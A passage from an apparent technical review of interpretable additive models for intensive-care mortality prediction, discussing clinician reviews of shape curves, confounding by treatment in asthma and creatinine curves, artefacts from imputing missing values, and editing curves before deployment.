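The researchers in the 2024 MIMIC-III experiment took a less formal approach, showing selected curves to four medical experts from different backgrounds and discussing whether the shapes were plausible. They asked no scored questions, so the conversations don't measure how often the experts misread a plot, but they give a better idea of how doctors judge one.

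The experts readily accepted the temperature and blood pressure curves, which matched both their experience and the SAPS severity score. In all three kinds of additive model, risk rose when either variable was too high or too low, and low values were especially harmful.

The GCS curve showed a rise in risk between scores of 13 and 14, which contradicted medical literature and the expectations of one of the experts. The rise disappeared when the researchers replaced the 24-hour average with the score from the end of the day.

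The experts' comments on another curve suggest a reason. The set of features with the end-of-day score also included the standard deviation of the GCS over the first 12 hours, and patients whose scores varied more had a lower predicted risk. Two of the experts explained that patients often arrive under anaesthesia after a major operation and then wake up as planned. Suppose such a patient has a GCS of 3 for four hours and 15 for the remaining twenty. With hourly readings, the average is

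$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 20 \times 15}{24} = 13.$$

A patient who is slightly confused all day, with a steady GCS of 14, may be in more danger than one who averages 13 while recovering from planned surgery. If enough of the patients averaging 13 were surgical, risk would rise between 13 and 14. Using only end-of-day scores would remove the rise, because the surgical patients would by then score 15. This explanation would account for both surprising curves, but the researchers did not test it, and the two sets of features differed in more than the GCS window.

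Knowing about anaesthesia makes the variation curve understandable, but using the curve to predict risk is still unsafe. A patient whose Glasgow Coma Scale score rises from 3 to 15 halfway through the 12 hours has the same standard deviation as one whose score falls from 15 to 3, and the curve lowers the predicted risk of both by the same amount. Two experts understood the curve but were concerned about including such logic in a model, because it would lower the predicted risk of a deteriorating patient.

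The experts disagreed about how the curves should be drawn. One preferred smooth curves and would not have minded a somewhat flatter, averaged line. Two found the abrupt steps in the EBM's age curve potentially confusing, since patients don't obviously change at a particular age. Another thought steps could be more useful for a variable with a narrow range, such as temperature, where a small change can matter. One of the experts who disliked the steps also said that the overall trend might matter more than small fluctuations. A team could reasonably choose the style for each variable, as long as it checks that a step is not just produced by the fitting method.

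The fourth expert raised a larger objection, that physiological systems always interact and that a model should represent this. Adding pairwise terms would meet the objection, but it would also bring in the heat maps that drew many complaints in Münster.

### From reading a curve to treating a patient

Larger studies of clinicians have since appeared, but most concern explanations of opaque models. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, for example, 206 clinicians answered objective questions about three displays of SHAP values for a model that predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube. The displays show how each variable's contribution to the prediction changes over several hours. A clinician who reads them well may not be able to check a shape function that applies to every patient, so the Münster questionnaire remains the closest evidence on that skill.

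Neither the questionnaire nor the expert consultation measured treatment decisions or patient outcomes. Explanations alone may not prevent bad decisions. In intensive care, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues found that clinicians responded differently to safe and unsafe AI advice, but that explanations did not stop them from following the unsafe advice (*Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI*). Reviewing curves before a model reaches the ward might work better because the reviewers are not under pressure to treat someone, but that would need a separate trial.

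Two of the four experts were uneasy about mortality prediction for reasons unrelated to the curves. One doubted that predicting a low chance of survival serves the aims of treatment, especially if the prediction influences decisions about end-of-life care. The other feared that a model could lead doctors to treat a dying patient aggressively and prolong the patient's suffering.

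## Treatment effects in the curves: asthma, creatinine and sodium

Two of the experts who looked at the consciousness curves pointed out that planned anaesthesia can make a patient's prospects look worse than they are. Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look less dangerous than it is. If doctors treat the condition quickly and well, patients who have it may die less often than other patients, and a model trained on their records will then give the condition a low risk.

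### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known example, which predates MIMIC. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but one of the other methods, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

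The rule described the records correctly. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues this care worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. The project team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not find out what else in the networks might need correcting. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

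Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to 14,199 patients from that project, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) had died. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque models. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since people with these conditions may get earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it.

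*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of these effects in the same pneumonia records. A history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%. The asthma effect is about −0.22 on the log-odds scale, which would reduce a predicted risk of 10.9% to 8.9%.

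That reduction makes the model more accurate on test patients from the same hospitals, because the asthmatic patients among them received the same fast care. A good AUROC therefore doesn't reveal the problem, which is called confounding by treatment. The model estimates the risk of death under the care that patients usually received, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if that person goes home. The records can't show that risk directly because they cover only patients who were in hospital. A hospital that used the 8.9% as a reason to send asthmatic patients home would take away the care that may have produced it.

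The treatment explanation is plausible and well known, but the evidence for it is limited. Caruana and colleagues do not compare asthmatic patients who went to intensive care with those who did not. A similar pattern appears among patients who were all already in intensive care. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied 2,469 MIMIC-III patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 125 patients with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, the death rate at any given time was 35% lower with stable asthma (95% interval 3% to 56%).

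Direct admission to intensive care cannot fully explain that difference, although earlier or closer care still could. Huang and colleagues suggest a biological explanation, in which the immune activity behind asthma also helps the body fight infection. Which explanation is right matters for triage, because a patient sent home would keep a biological advantage but not one that came from intensive care.

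### Four curves from MIMIC

In the main part of their study, Lengerich and colleagues looked for signs of treatment in intensive-care records. They fitted EBMs to 24,509 hospitalisations from MIMIC-II, 27,349 from MIMIC-III and 76,540 from MIMIC-IV, then compared the curves. For MIMIC-IV, they also plotted how often patients received certain treatments at each level of a blood test.

| Variable | Shape of the mortality curve | Change between databases | Treatment in MIMIC-IV |
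|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Highest at 3–5 mg/dL, then a sharp fall | Fall stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III | Continuous dialysis jumps at 3 and 6 mg/dL |
| Sodium | Lowest at 135–145 mEq/L, higher on both sides, falling again above 150 | Present in all three | More water and electrolyte replacement at about 150 mEq/L |
| Blood urea nitrogen | In MIMIC-II, a steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then a plateau up to 100 | Much smaller in later data | Not shown |
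| Age | Sudden rises at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the rise at 80 persists in all three | Not shown |

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, so a high level usually means that the kidneys are failing. Severity scores reflect this. APACHE II, for example, never lowers its points as creatinine rises above the healthy range. The MIMIC-IV curve also rises at first, but it peaks at about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls. Continuous dialysis, which cleans the blood around the clock, becomes much more common at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis and closer monitoring protect the patients with the highest levels, and that extending this care to patients with lower levels might save lives.

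The sodium curve has a similar peak. Sodium adds less to the predicted risk of patients above 155 mEq/L, who have a severe excess of sodium relative to water, than to that of patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Staff give more water and dilute fluids at around 150. Lengerich and colleagues think that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little. They warn that any accurate model trained on these records will learn the same ranking and could divert treatment from the people who need it most.

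They interpret the shrinking urea effect and the smoother age curve as signs that care has improved, but there are other possible reasons. They used any risk factor available in at least two of the databases, so the three models may have had different inputs, and part of urea's effect may have moved into the curve for creatinine, which also rises when the kidneys fail.

The comparison over time also covers less than the three decades Lengerich and colleagues describe, because MIMIC's records begin in 2001. The databases overlap, so a peak that appears in all three has not been found in three independent groups of patients.

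### How a threshold puts a peak in a curve

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and treatment habits to see which curve shapes they produce. A simpler example with invented numbers shows the main mechanism. Suppose a blood test has values from 0 to 8, and the risk of death without treatment is 5% times the value. With treatment, the risk is always 20%. Treatment raises the risk below 4, makes no difference at 4 and lowers it above 4.

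Now suppose doctors treat every patient at 6 or above. The observed risk climbs to 30% just below 6 and drops to 20% at 6.

| Test value | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Observed, everyone treated from 6 | Observed, treatment phased in from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Just below 6 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
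| 6 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 7 | 35% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 8 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Treatment would lower the risk of death for patients with creatinine levels between 4 and 6. For a patient at 5, the risk would fall by five percentage points. If 1,000 patients were spread evenly between 4 and 6, treating them all would prevent about 50 deaths.

The last column describes looser practice, in which the share of patients treated rises steadily from zero at 4 to 100% at 8. A smooth hump that peaks at 6 replaces the sudden drop. A gradual peak like the one in the creatinine curve could therefore come from a guideline that doctors follow only roughly.

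A threshold can also be too low. If doctors treated everyone from 2 upwards, the observed risk would jump from 10% to 20% at 2, and patients between 2 and 4 would be worse off for being treated. With a threshold of exactly 4, the observed risk would rise gradually to 20% and stay there. In this simple example, the curve shows whether treatment starts too late or too early. That inference depends on knowing that the treatment caused the drop, which the example assumes.

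### Two automated tests for suspicious shapes

A model with dozens of curves has too many bends and steps to check by eye, so Lengerich and colleagues automated the search. Their first test looks for sudden steps. It takes a threshold $t_j$ on a curve $f$ and replaces the section around it with a straight line between the neighbouring thresholds:

$$\tilde f(x) = y_{j-1} + \frac{x-t_{j-1}}{t_{j+1}-t_{j-1}}\,(y_{j+1}-y_{j-1}).$$

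Here $y_{j-1}$ and $y_{j+1}$ are the heights of the curve at those neighbours. The test then compares how well the two versions fit the patients' outcomes:

$$T = \ln P(\text{outcomes}\mid f) - \ln P(\text{outcomes}\mid \tilde f).$$

A positive $T$ is evidence for the step. Suppose 30 of 100 patients just below a threshold died and 20 of 100 just above it. The step version predicts risks of 30% and 20%. A straight line between those levels gives the two groups average risks of 27.5% and 22.5%. If every patient is assigned the group average, $T$ is 0.34, so the outcomes are only 1.4 times as likely under the step as under the line. With 1,000 patients on each side and the same death rates, $T$ would be 3.4 and the outcomes would be about 29 times as likely under the step. The test therefore has little power at extreme values, where there are few patients.

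The comparison also favors the step if it uses the patients the model was trained on, because the algorithm placed the step to fit them. Simulations by Chang, Tan and colleagues showed that tree-based methods can also produce jumps where the true curve is smooth. Lengerich and colleagues refitted the model on 100 resampled datasets to see which details persist, but a false jump that the method produces every time would persist too.

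The second test looks for changes of direction. It calculates the slope around each threshold,

$$s_j = \frac{y_{j+1}-y_{j-1}}{t_{j+1}-t_{j-1}},$$

and keeps only its sign, ignoring slopes of zero. A rising and then falling curve might give + + + + − − − −. A standard statistical method for finding change points then estimates where the run of plus signs gives way to minus signs. One stray minus among many pluses is weaker evidence of a change than a long run. Because the test ignores the size of the slopes, a slight but steady decline can look just as convincing as a steep one.

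Lengerich and colleagues limit this search to peaks because valleys are common and usually harmless, since most measurements have a healthy range with more danger on either side. In the pneumonia data, the creatinine curve has a valley at the healthy level of about 1 mg/dL and a peak at about 3.5. The peak is much harder to explain biologically, because it would mean that moderate kidney failure is more dangerous than severe kidney failure.

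Steps at round numbers are suspicious for a similar reason. Doctors' decisions might change abruptly when a patient turns 80, but the body does not. But the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues had jumps at 67 and 86, which are not round numbers. They suggested that the jump at 67 might come from retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the jump at 86 might come from different treatment of patients over 85 or be an artefact of the model. The persistent step at 80 in MIMIC is a good reason to check whether care changes around that age, but without treatment data it is not evidence that it does.

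### Other explanations for the creatinine peak

Both tests detect shapes, and several causes can produce the same shape. The example's curve would be identical if the treatment did nothing, and starting it earlier would then save nobody, provided the patients were mixed as follows. In this version, acutely ill patients have a risk of 5% times the test value, and patients on long-term dialysis have a risk of 10%. No dialysis patients have values below 6, but they make up half the patients just above it. The observed risk therefore climbs to 30% and drops to 20% at 6, as before. If the dialysis patients' share grows to two-thirds at 8, the risk there is still 20%.

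Long-term dialysis patients fit this description fairly well. Their creatinine is always high, so a high reading does not necessarily mean that something new has gone wrong. Chan and Ostermann (2013), in *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, review a large database study in which 20.8% of these patients died in intensive care, compared with 54.1% of patients who needed dialysis for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Only 25.6% of the long-term patients had more than two other failing organs, compared with 75.4% of the acute group. In one Canadian study, APACHE II predicted 2.5 times as many deaths among long-term patients as occurred. The methods Lengerich and colleagues describe do not exclude these patients from the MIMIC data.

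Long-term dialysis is unlikely to be the only cause, however, because a similar pattern appears in patients who were not on it. In *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022) excluded patients with long-term dialysis or advanced chronic kidney disease. Their main analysis covered 1,600 patients from many American hospitals, all of whom received dialysis for acute kidney injury. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL before dialysis had died, compared with 21.9% of those at 4 or above. After adjustment for other measurements, the odds of death were still 1.77 times as high in the low-creatinine group. An analysis of 694 MIMIC-III patients gave consistent results.

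Everyone in that study had dialysis, so the difference cannot come from only high-creatinine patients getting it. Better dialysis for those patients doesn't explain it either. Continuous dialysis was more common in the low-creatinine group, at 39.2% against 17.5%, probably because doctors prefer it for unstable patients.

Low creatinine can be a bad sign for reasons unrelated to the kidneys. Muscle produces creatinine, so frail patients make less of it. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality* could not rule out that low muscle mass explained the higher death rate at low creatinine levels. Excess fluid also dilutes creatinine. In the study by Chang, Wu and colleagues, 30.1% of the low-creatinine group had fluid overload, compared with 13.7% of the high-creatinine group.

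Selection also complicates that study. A doctor may start dialysis in someone with a creatinine of 8 largely because their kidneys are failing, whereas a patient with a creatinine of 2 usually needs another urgent reason, such as fluid in the lungs. Among patients on dialysis, those with low creatinine are therefore likely to be sicker in other ways. The study shows that risk can fall as creatinine rises even when everyone receives dialysis, but it does not measure how much of the peak in the full MIMIC population arises this way.

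Admission to intensive care can have the same effect on the full population. Chan and Ostermann cite British data on long-term dialysis patients, in which 8.6% of intensive-care admissions were for fluid overload or abnormal blood salts, problems that dialysis can often correct. A patient with moderately raised creatinine is more likely to be admitted for something else, such as septic shock. If the model's other variables do not fully capture how ill that patient is, the creatinine curve will reflect part of the difference.

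Dialysis could even create the peak, because it lowers the measurement by removing creatinine from the blood. If a patient arrives at 8 mg/dL and dialysis lowers the reading to 4, a model that uses later readings or an average will place a very ill patient in the middle of the curve. One simulation by Lengerich and colleagues includes a treatment that lowers the measurement itself. Using only readings from before dialysis would remove this problem.

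The creatinine curve shows only creatinine's contribution to a patient's total risk, with the other variables held fixed. Lengerich and colleagues write that treatment has brought the risk of patients with severely raised creatinine below that of patients with healthy levels, but the curve alone doesn't show this. Someone with a creatinine of 8 usually has raised urea as well, and often other abnormal results that add to the sum, so their total risk can be high even where the creatinine curve is low.

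Very high values are uncommon, so a few unusual patients can pull down the end of a curve. Filled-in values for missing tests can also distort it. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data may explain some sudden steps. Sparse data seem less likely to explain the whole creatinine peak, because it appears in a large database and risk also falls at high levels in the separate pneumonia records.

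### What the treatment records add

The treatment plots are Lengerich and colleagues' strongest evidence. They show that care changes near some of the values where the curves bend, as it must if treatment explains the bends.

The sodium plots fit that explanation well, because fluid replacement increases at about the level where risk starts to fall. The creatinine plots fit less well. Use of continuous dialysis first jumps at 3 mg/dL, but risk is highest from 3 to 5. If that first jump protected many patients, the curve should flatten or fall there. The patients who get dialysis at 3 might be the sickest, which would hide a benefit, but the same argument makes it difficult to attribute the lower risk above 6 to dialysis.

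Neither pair of plots shows that treated patients did better than they would have done untreated. Staff may withhold intensive treatment from dying patients, whose deaths would then raise the death rate of the untreated group and make the treated group look good by comparison. A stronger analysis of existing records would compare patients just on either side of a treatment threshold, say with creatinine of 5.9 and 6.1. Small laboratory errors would put many of them on one side or the other almost by chance. If dialysis became much more common at 6, deaths dropped there and the patients were otherwise alike, treatment would be a convincing explanation for the drop. This method works best when doctors follow the threshold strictly. It measures the benefit only for patients near 6, so it could not show what would happen if doctors treated more patients at 3 or 4.

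Randomised trials have come closer to answering that question, and their results are discouraging. In *Multidisciplinary guidelines on renal replacement therapy in intensive care medicine*, Meersch-Dini and colleagues (2026) summarise a review of 12 trials with 4,826 patients that compared early with late dialysis for acute kidney injury. Deaths within 30 days were 0.97 times as frequent with an early start (interval 0.87 to 1.09). Under the guideline, doctors may hold off dialysis in patients whose only problem is a raised creatinine or urea level. They also report that continuous and intermittent dialysis lead to similar survival.

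The largest of the trials, STARRT-AKI, randomised 2,927 patients in 15 countries. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* estimated a difference of 0.13 percentage points in deaths by 90 days, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 3.4. An average benefit of five points, as in the invented example, would lie well outside that range. According to Meersch-Dini and colleagues, survivors in the early group were also more likely to still depend on dialysis after 90 days (10.4%, compared with 6.0% in the other group). Only 61.8% of all patients assigned to the later start ever received dialysis.

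These trials do not rule out every version of the proposal. They compared starting times in patients with acute kidney injury and did not assign patients to creatinine thresholds. An analysis of ten trials, *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients*, found no overall effect on deaths, but fewer deaths with an early start among surgical patients and among those who received continuous dialysis. Subgroup results are often due to chance, although the one for continuous dialysis concerns the treatment that Lengerich and colleagues studied. Starting dialysis very late may also be harmful. Still, the trials make it unlikely that giving dialysis to most patients with moderately raised creatinine would flatten the peak.

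A direct test would randomly assign patients, or whole intensive-care units, to a lower treatment threshold or to current practice, then count deaths and complications in both groups. For sodium, the lower threshold might mean correcting levels between 145 and 150 mEq/L more actively. A trial that randomised individuals would need roughly 1,100 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 25% to 20%, the gap at a value of 5 in the invented example. Lengerich and colleagues agree that only prospective studies can establish that thresholds cause deaths.

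The asthma question is harder to settle with a trial, which would have to withhold intensive care from people who may need it. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to obtain unbiased data is usually unethical. A hospital using a pneumonia model for admissions would have to decide what to do with its asthma term without knowing how risky pneumonia is for asthma patients treated at home.

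## Missing measurements and filled-in values in the curves

Staff choose what to measure, so their decisions shape the records even before treatment starts. They order a blood gas test for a patient who is struggling to breathe and may skip it for one who looks well. A missing value can therefore help to predict death. Missing values are also common in the MIMIC-III data that Van Ness and Udell prepared from the benchmark's 17 variables, where 17% of patients have no recorded heart rate, 40% no blood pH and 81% no inspired oxygen fraction.

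Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness:

| Kind | What the gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | A laboratory drops a tube of blood |
| Missing at random | Only values that staff did record | Doctors skip a urea test when the recorded temperature is normal |
| Missing not at random | The unrecorded value itself, or something else outside the record | Doctors skip a blood gas test because the patient's skin colour and breathing suggest plenty of oxygen |

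The term "missing at random" is confusing because the gaps aren't random and depend on recorded values. These gaps are also hard to distinguish from those "missing not at random", because checking would require the unrecorded values.

Even perfect imputation can discard information that is useful for prediction. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*. Their example works roughly like this, with invented numbers. Patients die if they have both of two particular signs, except that chance reverses the outcome for 20% of them. Staff notice things that nobody writes down, so whether they test for one of the signs matches the outcome in 90% of cases. A model that is given the true value in place of every gap is right 80% of the time, while one that is given which values were missing can be right at least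 90% of the time.

### Learning why a value is missing

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses EBMs to study why values are missing and to find where imputation distorts the curves. Most of its examples come from MIMIC-II.

EBMs were also used to study why values were missing. Instead of death, each one predicted whether a particular variable was missing, using all the other variables and the patient's outcome. Across the nine features with gaps, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.999 and was above 0.84 for seven, so most of the gaps followed a clear pattern.

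In the curves, a missing bilirubin result (a blood test of liver function) added an average of 0.93 to the log-odds that sodium was missing too, while a recorded bilirubin subtracted 0.4, whatever its level. This is probably because the larger panel of blood tests includes both substances, while the basic panel includes sodium but not bilirubin. Urea was more likely to be missing when temperature was between 36 and 37.5 °C, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for patients without a fever.

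Chen and colleagues also propose a test for whether values are missing completely at random. They code every missing value as an impossible number, such as −5 for bilirubin, so that unmeasured patients get their own step on the curve. If values are missing completely at random, these patients have average risk, and the step should be close to zero after centring. The test compares the step's height with its standard error. For bilirubin, it rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random.

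Chen and colleagues compared the new test with Little's test, the usual method, by deleting ages from MIMIC-II. When they deleted 20% or 30% of ages at random, the new test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets, compared with 5.5% to 7% for Little's. They count this as an advantage, but both tests had a target false-alarm rate of 5%, which Little's roughly achieved. Little's also detected every dataset with non-random gaps, while the new test missed about one in ten. The better reason to use the new test is that a doctor can see the result on the plot.

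### The dip in the oxygen curve

The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. It is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A healthy person breathing room air has a ratio of about 95/0.21, or 450, and a lower ratio means the lungs are working less well. According to Chen and colleagues, clinicians often judge oxygen levels by pinching a fingertip, and do not measure the ratio if the colour returns quickly.

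In their MIMIC-II data, 60% of patients have no measured ratio, and the dataset fills in the average of the other 40%, 323.6. The EBM's curve generally falls as the ratio rises, but it dips sharply at about 323. Risk there drops to roughly the level of patients with ratios above 1000, then jumps back up just past the dip. Agarwal and colleagues and Chang and colleagues found the same dip in MIMIC-II but place it at 332. The difference could come from another version of the data or from two swapped digits.

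In an invented example of how the dip arises, 6,000 of 10,000 patients never had their ratio measured, and imputation puts them all in the same bin as 100 patients whose measured ratio is close to the average.

| Patients in the bin | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Never measured | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| Together | 6,100 | 315 | 5.2% |

If the neighbouring bins also have a death rate of 15%, the curve drops by about 1.2 on the log-odds scale at this point. The predicted risk is almost exactly right for the 6,000 unmeasured patients, but it is only a third of the real risk for the 100 measured patients. Overall accuracy barely falls, because the errors affect one patient in a hundred and the test data contain the same filled-in values. Chen and colleagues report that the dip in the real data also does little harm to accuracy, but they warn that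 the model could underestimate the risk for patients with a true ratio near 323.

A smooth curve can make the effect of filled-in values harder to notice. Chang and colleagues found that their spline could not drop sharply enough to fit the unmeasured patients. This distorted the curve between 300 and 600, where it underestimated risk throughout.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a simple way to recognise the problem. A sudden change at exactly the variable's average, towards the risk of healthy patients, probably comes from imputation. Chen and colleagues automated the search. For bins of equal width, their method measures how sharply the curve bends at bin $k$ by a quantity proportional to

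$$f_{k-1} - 2f_k + f_{k+1},$$

where $f_k$ is the height of the curve in that bin. An algorithm then flags the most extreme 5% or so of all bins. If a flagged bin contains the variable's average, the method warns of a harmful imputation. It gave this warning for 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II. Fewer than one would be expected if bins at the average were no more likely than others to be flagged. One of the four was heart rate, whose spike was too small for the researchers to notice by eye.

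An opaque model trained on the same data would probably learn the dip as well. A boosted-tree ensemble needs only two splits, one on each side of 323.6, to separate the patients at that value. Its AUROC would look fine, and a doctor reading its SHAP values might conclude that a measured ratio of 323 lowers a patient's risk. Plotting SHAP values for thousands of patients could reveal the dip, but only if someone thought to check. However, an opaque model could use other variables, such as pH from the same blood sample, to distinguish patients with measured ratios from those with filled-in ones. A plain additive model has to give both groups the same contribution for the ratio.

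### What each remedy does to the plot

| Method | Effect on the plot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | A dip or spike at the average | Wrong risk for patients measured near the average |
| Imputation from similar patients or other variables | Changes over a wide range, and small spikes | The damage is hard to see |
| Separate "unknown" bin | A curve for measured patients and a separate value for the rest | Depends on when staff order the test |
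| Missing-value indicators with adjustments | Extra versions of some curves, for use when another variable is missing | Many possible terms, and the same dependence on ordering habits |

More elaborate imputation may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried nearest neighbours, which fills a gap with the average value of the most similar patients, and MissForest, which repeatedly predicts each missing variable from the others with random forests. On MIMIC-II, both methods changed the P/F curve across the range from 0 to 800 instead of at a single point, and lowered the predicted risk for patients with poor lung function. They also added many small spikes to the urea curve.

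Chen and colleagues argue that the imputed ratios were too low. They may be right, because both methods rely on data from measured patients, whose lungs were probably worse. But the true ratios of the unmeasured patients were more likely around 450 than near 1000, as Chen and colleagues suggest. At normal air pressure, even perfect lungs cannot produce a ratio much above 700. Recorded values near 1000 are probably errors, such as pairing a blood sample taken on 50% oxygen with the setting for room air.

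Imputing from other variables also means the plots no longer describe the whole calculation. In an example from McTavish and colleagues, the software replaces a missing $x_3$ with $x_1 + 2x_2$. The contribution $f_3(x_1 + 2x_2)$ then depends on two other variables, and nobody could work it out from the curves without knowing the imputation rule.

A separate bin for missing values avoids this. In the invented example, it would give the unmeasured patients a risk of 5% and the measured ones 15%. Hegselmann and colleagues in Münster coded gaps in their MIMIC-III model as −1 and forced the software to keep them in their own bin, so that they could not share one with very low real values. They report that switching from mean imputation to this bin changed the AUROC of the 34-feature model only from 0.851 to 0.852 and the AUPRC from 0.465 to 0.463, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either method.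 In their comments on the plots, the doctors praised the unknown areas once and complained three times that in some heat maps only the unknown area showed a clear effect.

DNAMite, the neural additive model described earlier, automatically gives every variable a bin for missing values. In Van Ness and Udell's benchmark model, respiratory rate was the most important variable overall but only the fourth most important among patients who had a measurement. Much of its importance came from the bin for unmeasured patients, who had a far lower predicted risk. Van Ness and Udell explain that staff are more likely to monitor the breathing of critically ill patients.

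The missing rates suggest another explanation. Heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and all three blood pressures are each missing for 17.2% or 17.3% of patients, so the same patients probably lack all six. These patients may have been on an ordinary ward when the measurements were due, since the study required 48 hours between a patient's first admission and last discharge, but not 48 hours in intensive care. The six missing bins would then mark nearly the same patients, and the model could shift the effect between them, as it can with the overlapping GCS scores, so the prominence of respiratory rate would be partly arbitrary.

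McTavish and colleagues take the idea further with M-GAM, an additive model that can also change a variable's curve when another variable is missing. With one kind of gap, the contribution of variable $j$ is

$$f_j(x_j) + \beta_j m_j + \sum_{k \neq j} m_k\, g_{jk}(x_j),$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if variable $k$ is missing and 0 otherwise, and the terms in $x_j$ are zero when $x_j$ itself is missing. If pH is missing, for example, the model might use a steeper curve for respiratory rate. Each version of a curve still depends on a single measured value, so it can be plotted. The difficulty is the number of versions. The MIMIC-III dataset in the study has 49 features, which allow 49 × 48 = 2,352 adjustments. M-GAM therefore penalises every term it uses, and the researchers limited each model to 100 non-zero coefficients.

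No other method, including opaque models trained on ten imputed copies of the data, clearly beat M-GAM on records from 30,238 MIMIC-III patients or on three other datasets. M-GAM was much more accurate when the researchers deleted extra values from credit and breast cancer records, but they made those deletions depend on the outcome, so the pattern of missing values partly revealed the outcome.

Clinicians' preferences are less clear. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed staff at French trauma centres, most of them in anaesthesia or intensive care. They received 55 responses, 20 of them complete. Participants considered a patient who might be in shock from blood loss, with a value missing from the record. Almost all of the 23 who answered said learning the average haemoglobin level did not affect their decision. Yet when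 participants chose between methods, mean imputation was among the most popular, picked in roughly 35% to 40% of cases for risk scores and decision trees. The survey included no model with curved shape functions, so it is only indirect evidence about unknown bins.

### When another hospital orders tests differently

The risk a model learns for an unknown bin depends on why values were missing in the hospital that supplied the data. In the invented example, suppose that 20% of the 4,000 measured patients died, which makes the overall death rate 11%. A second hospital treats identical patients but tests a random 40% of them because its blood gas machine is often out of order. Its unmeasured patients have a death rate of 11%, but the model still predicts the 5% it learned from the first hospital. Mean imputation would fail in much the same way.

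A hospital that measures more patients can have the opposite problem. In pneumonia records that Chen and colleagues examined, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, apparently because it was normal, and these missing values were coded as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The EBM gave patients at zero a contribution of −0.04, which is reasonable, but it assigned +0.22 to the empty range. At a hospital that recorded every heart rate, the model would therefore raise the predicted risk for patients whose heart rate was normal.

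Values can also be missing because a form did not ask for them. Chen and colleagues trained an EBM to predict infant deaths from American birth records for 2013, when about 10% of records came from areas still using an older certificate that did not ask for the father's education. Infants in these records had a slightly lower risk than average, probably because the areas differed in other ways, since the gap had nothing to do with the individual father. The risk was slightly raised when the form asked but the parents did not answer. A single bin for unknown values would have mixed the two groups. As more areas adopted the new form, the group with the old one would shrink and perhaps change, making the contribution learned in 2013 less reliable.

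M-GAM can give each reason for a missing value its own term, but only if the hospital records the reason. In intensive care, this might separate tests that nobody ordered from results that went missing. McTavish and colleagues warn that models using missingness are especially vulnerable to changes in the data, but argue that readable models at least make such changes easier to monitor. Before using such a model, a hospital could compare its rates of missing values with those in the training data, and check whether its patients with missing measurements die about as often as the model predicts.

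## Inspecting, deleting and editing curves before use

A reviewer who finds a suspicious dip or peak can leave it alone, delete the whole curve or redraw part of it. Because the model is a sum, deleting or redrawing one curve leaves the others unchanged. In their 2022 study, Hegselmann and colleagues carried out such a review on the Münster readmission model, which predicts whether patients leaving intensive care will return or die within three days. They recorded which curves the reviewers removed and why.

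### From 1,423 curves to 85

The records covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 891 (5.7%) were followed by a return or death within three days. The team left out 3,975 stays after which the hospital could not follow the patient for three days, often because the patient had gone home or to another facility.

With one curve for every feature, the model had 1,423 curves. The eventual review took about three minutes per plot, so reading all of them would have taken some 70 hours. The team therefore had an algorithm rank the curves by importance, the average size of a curve's contribution regardless of its sign:

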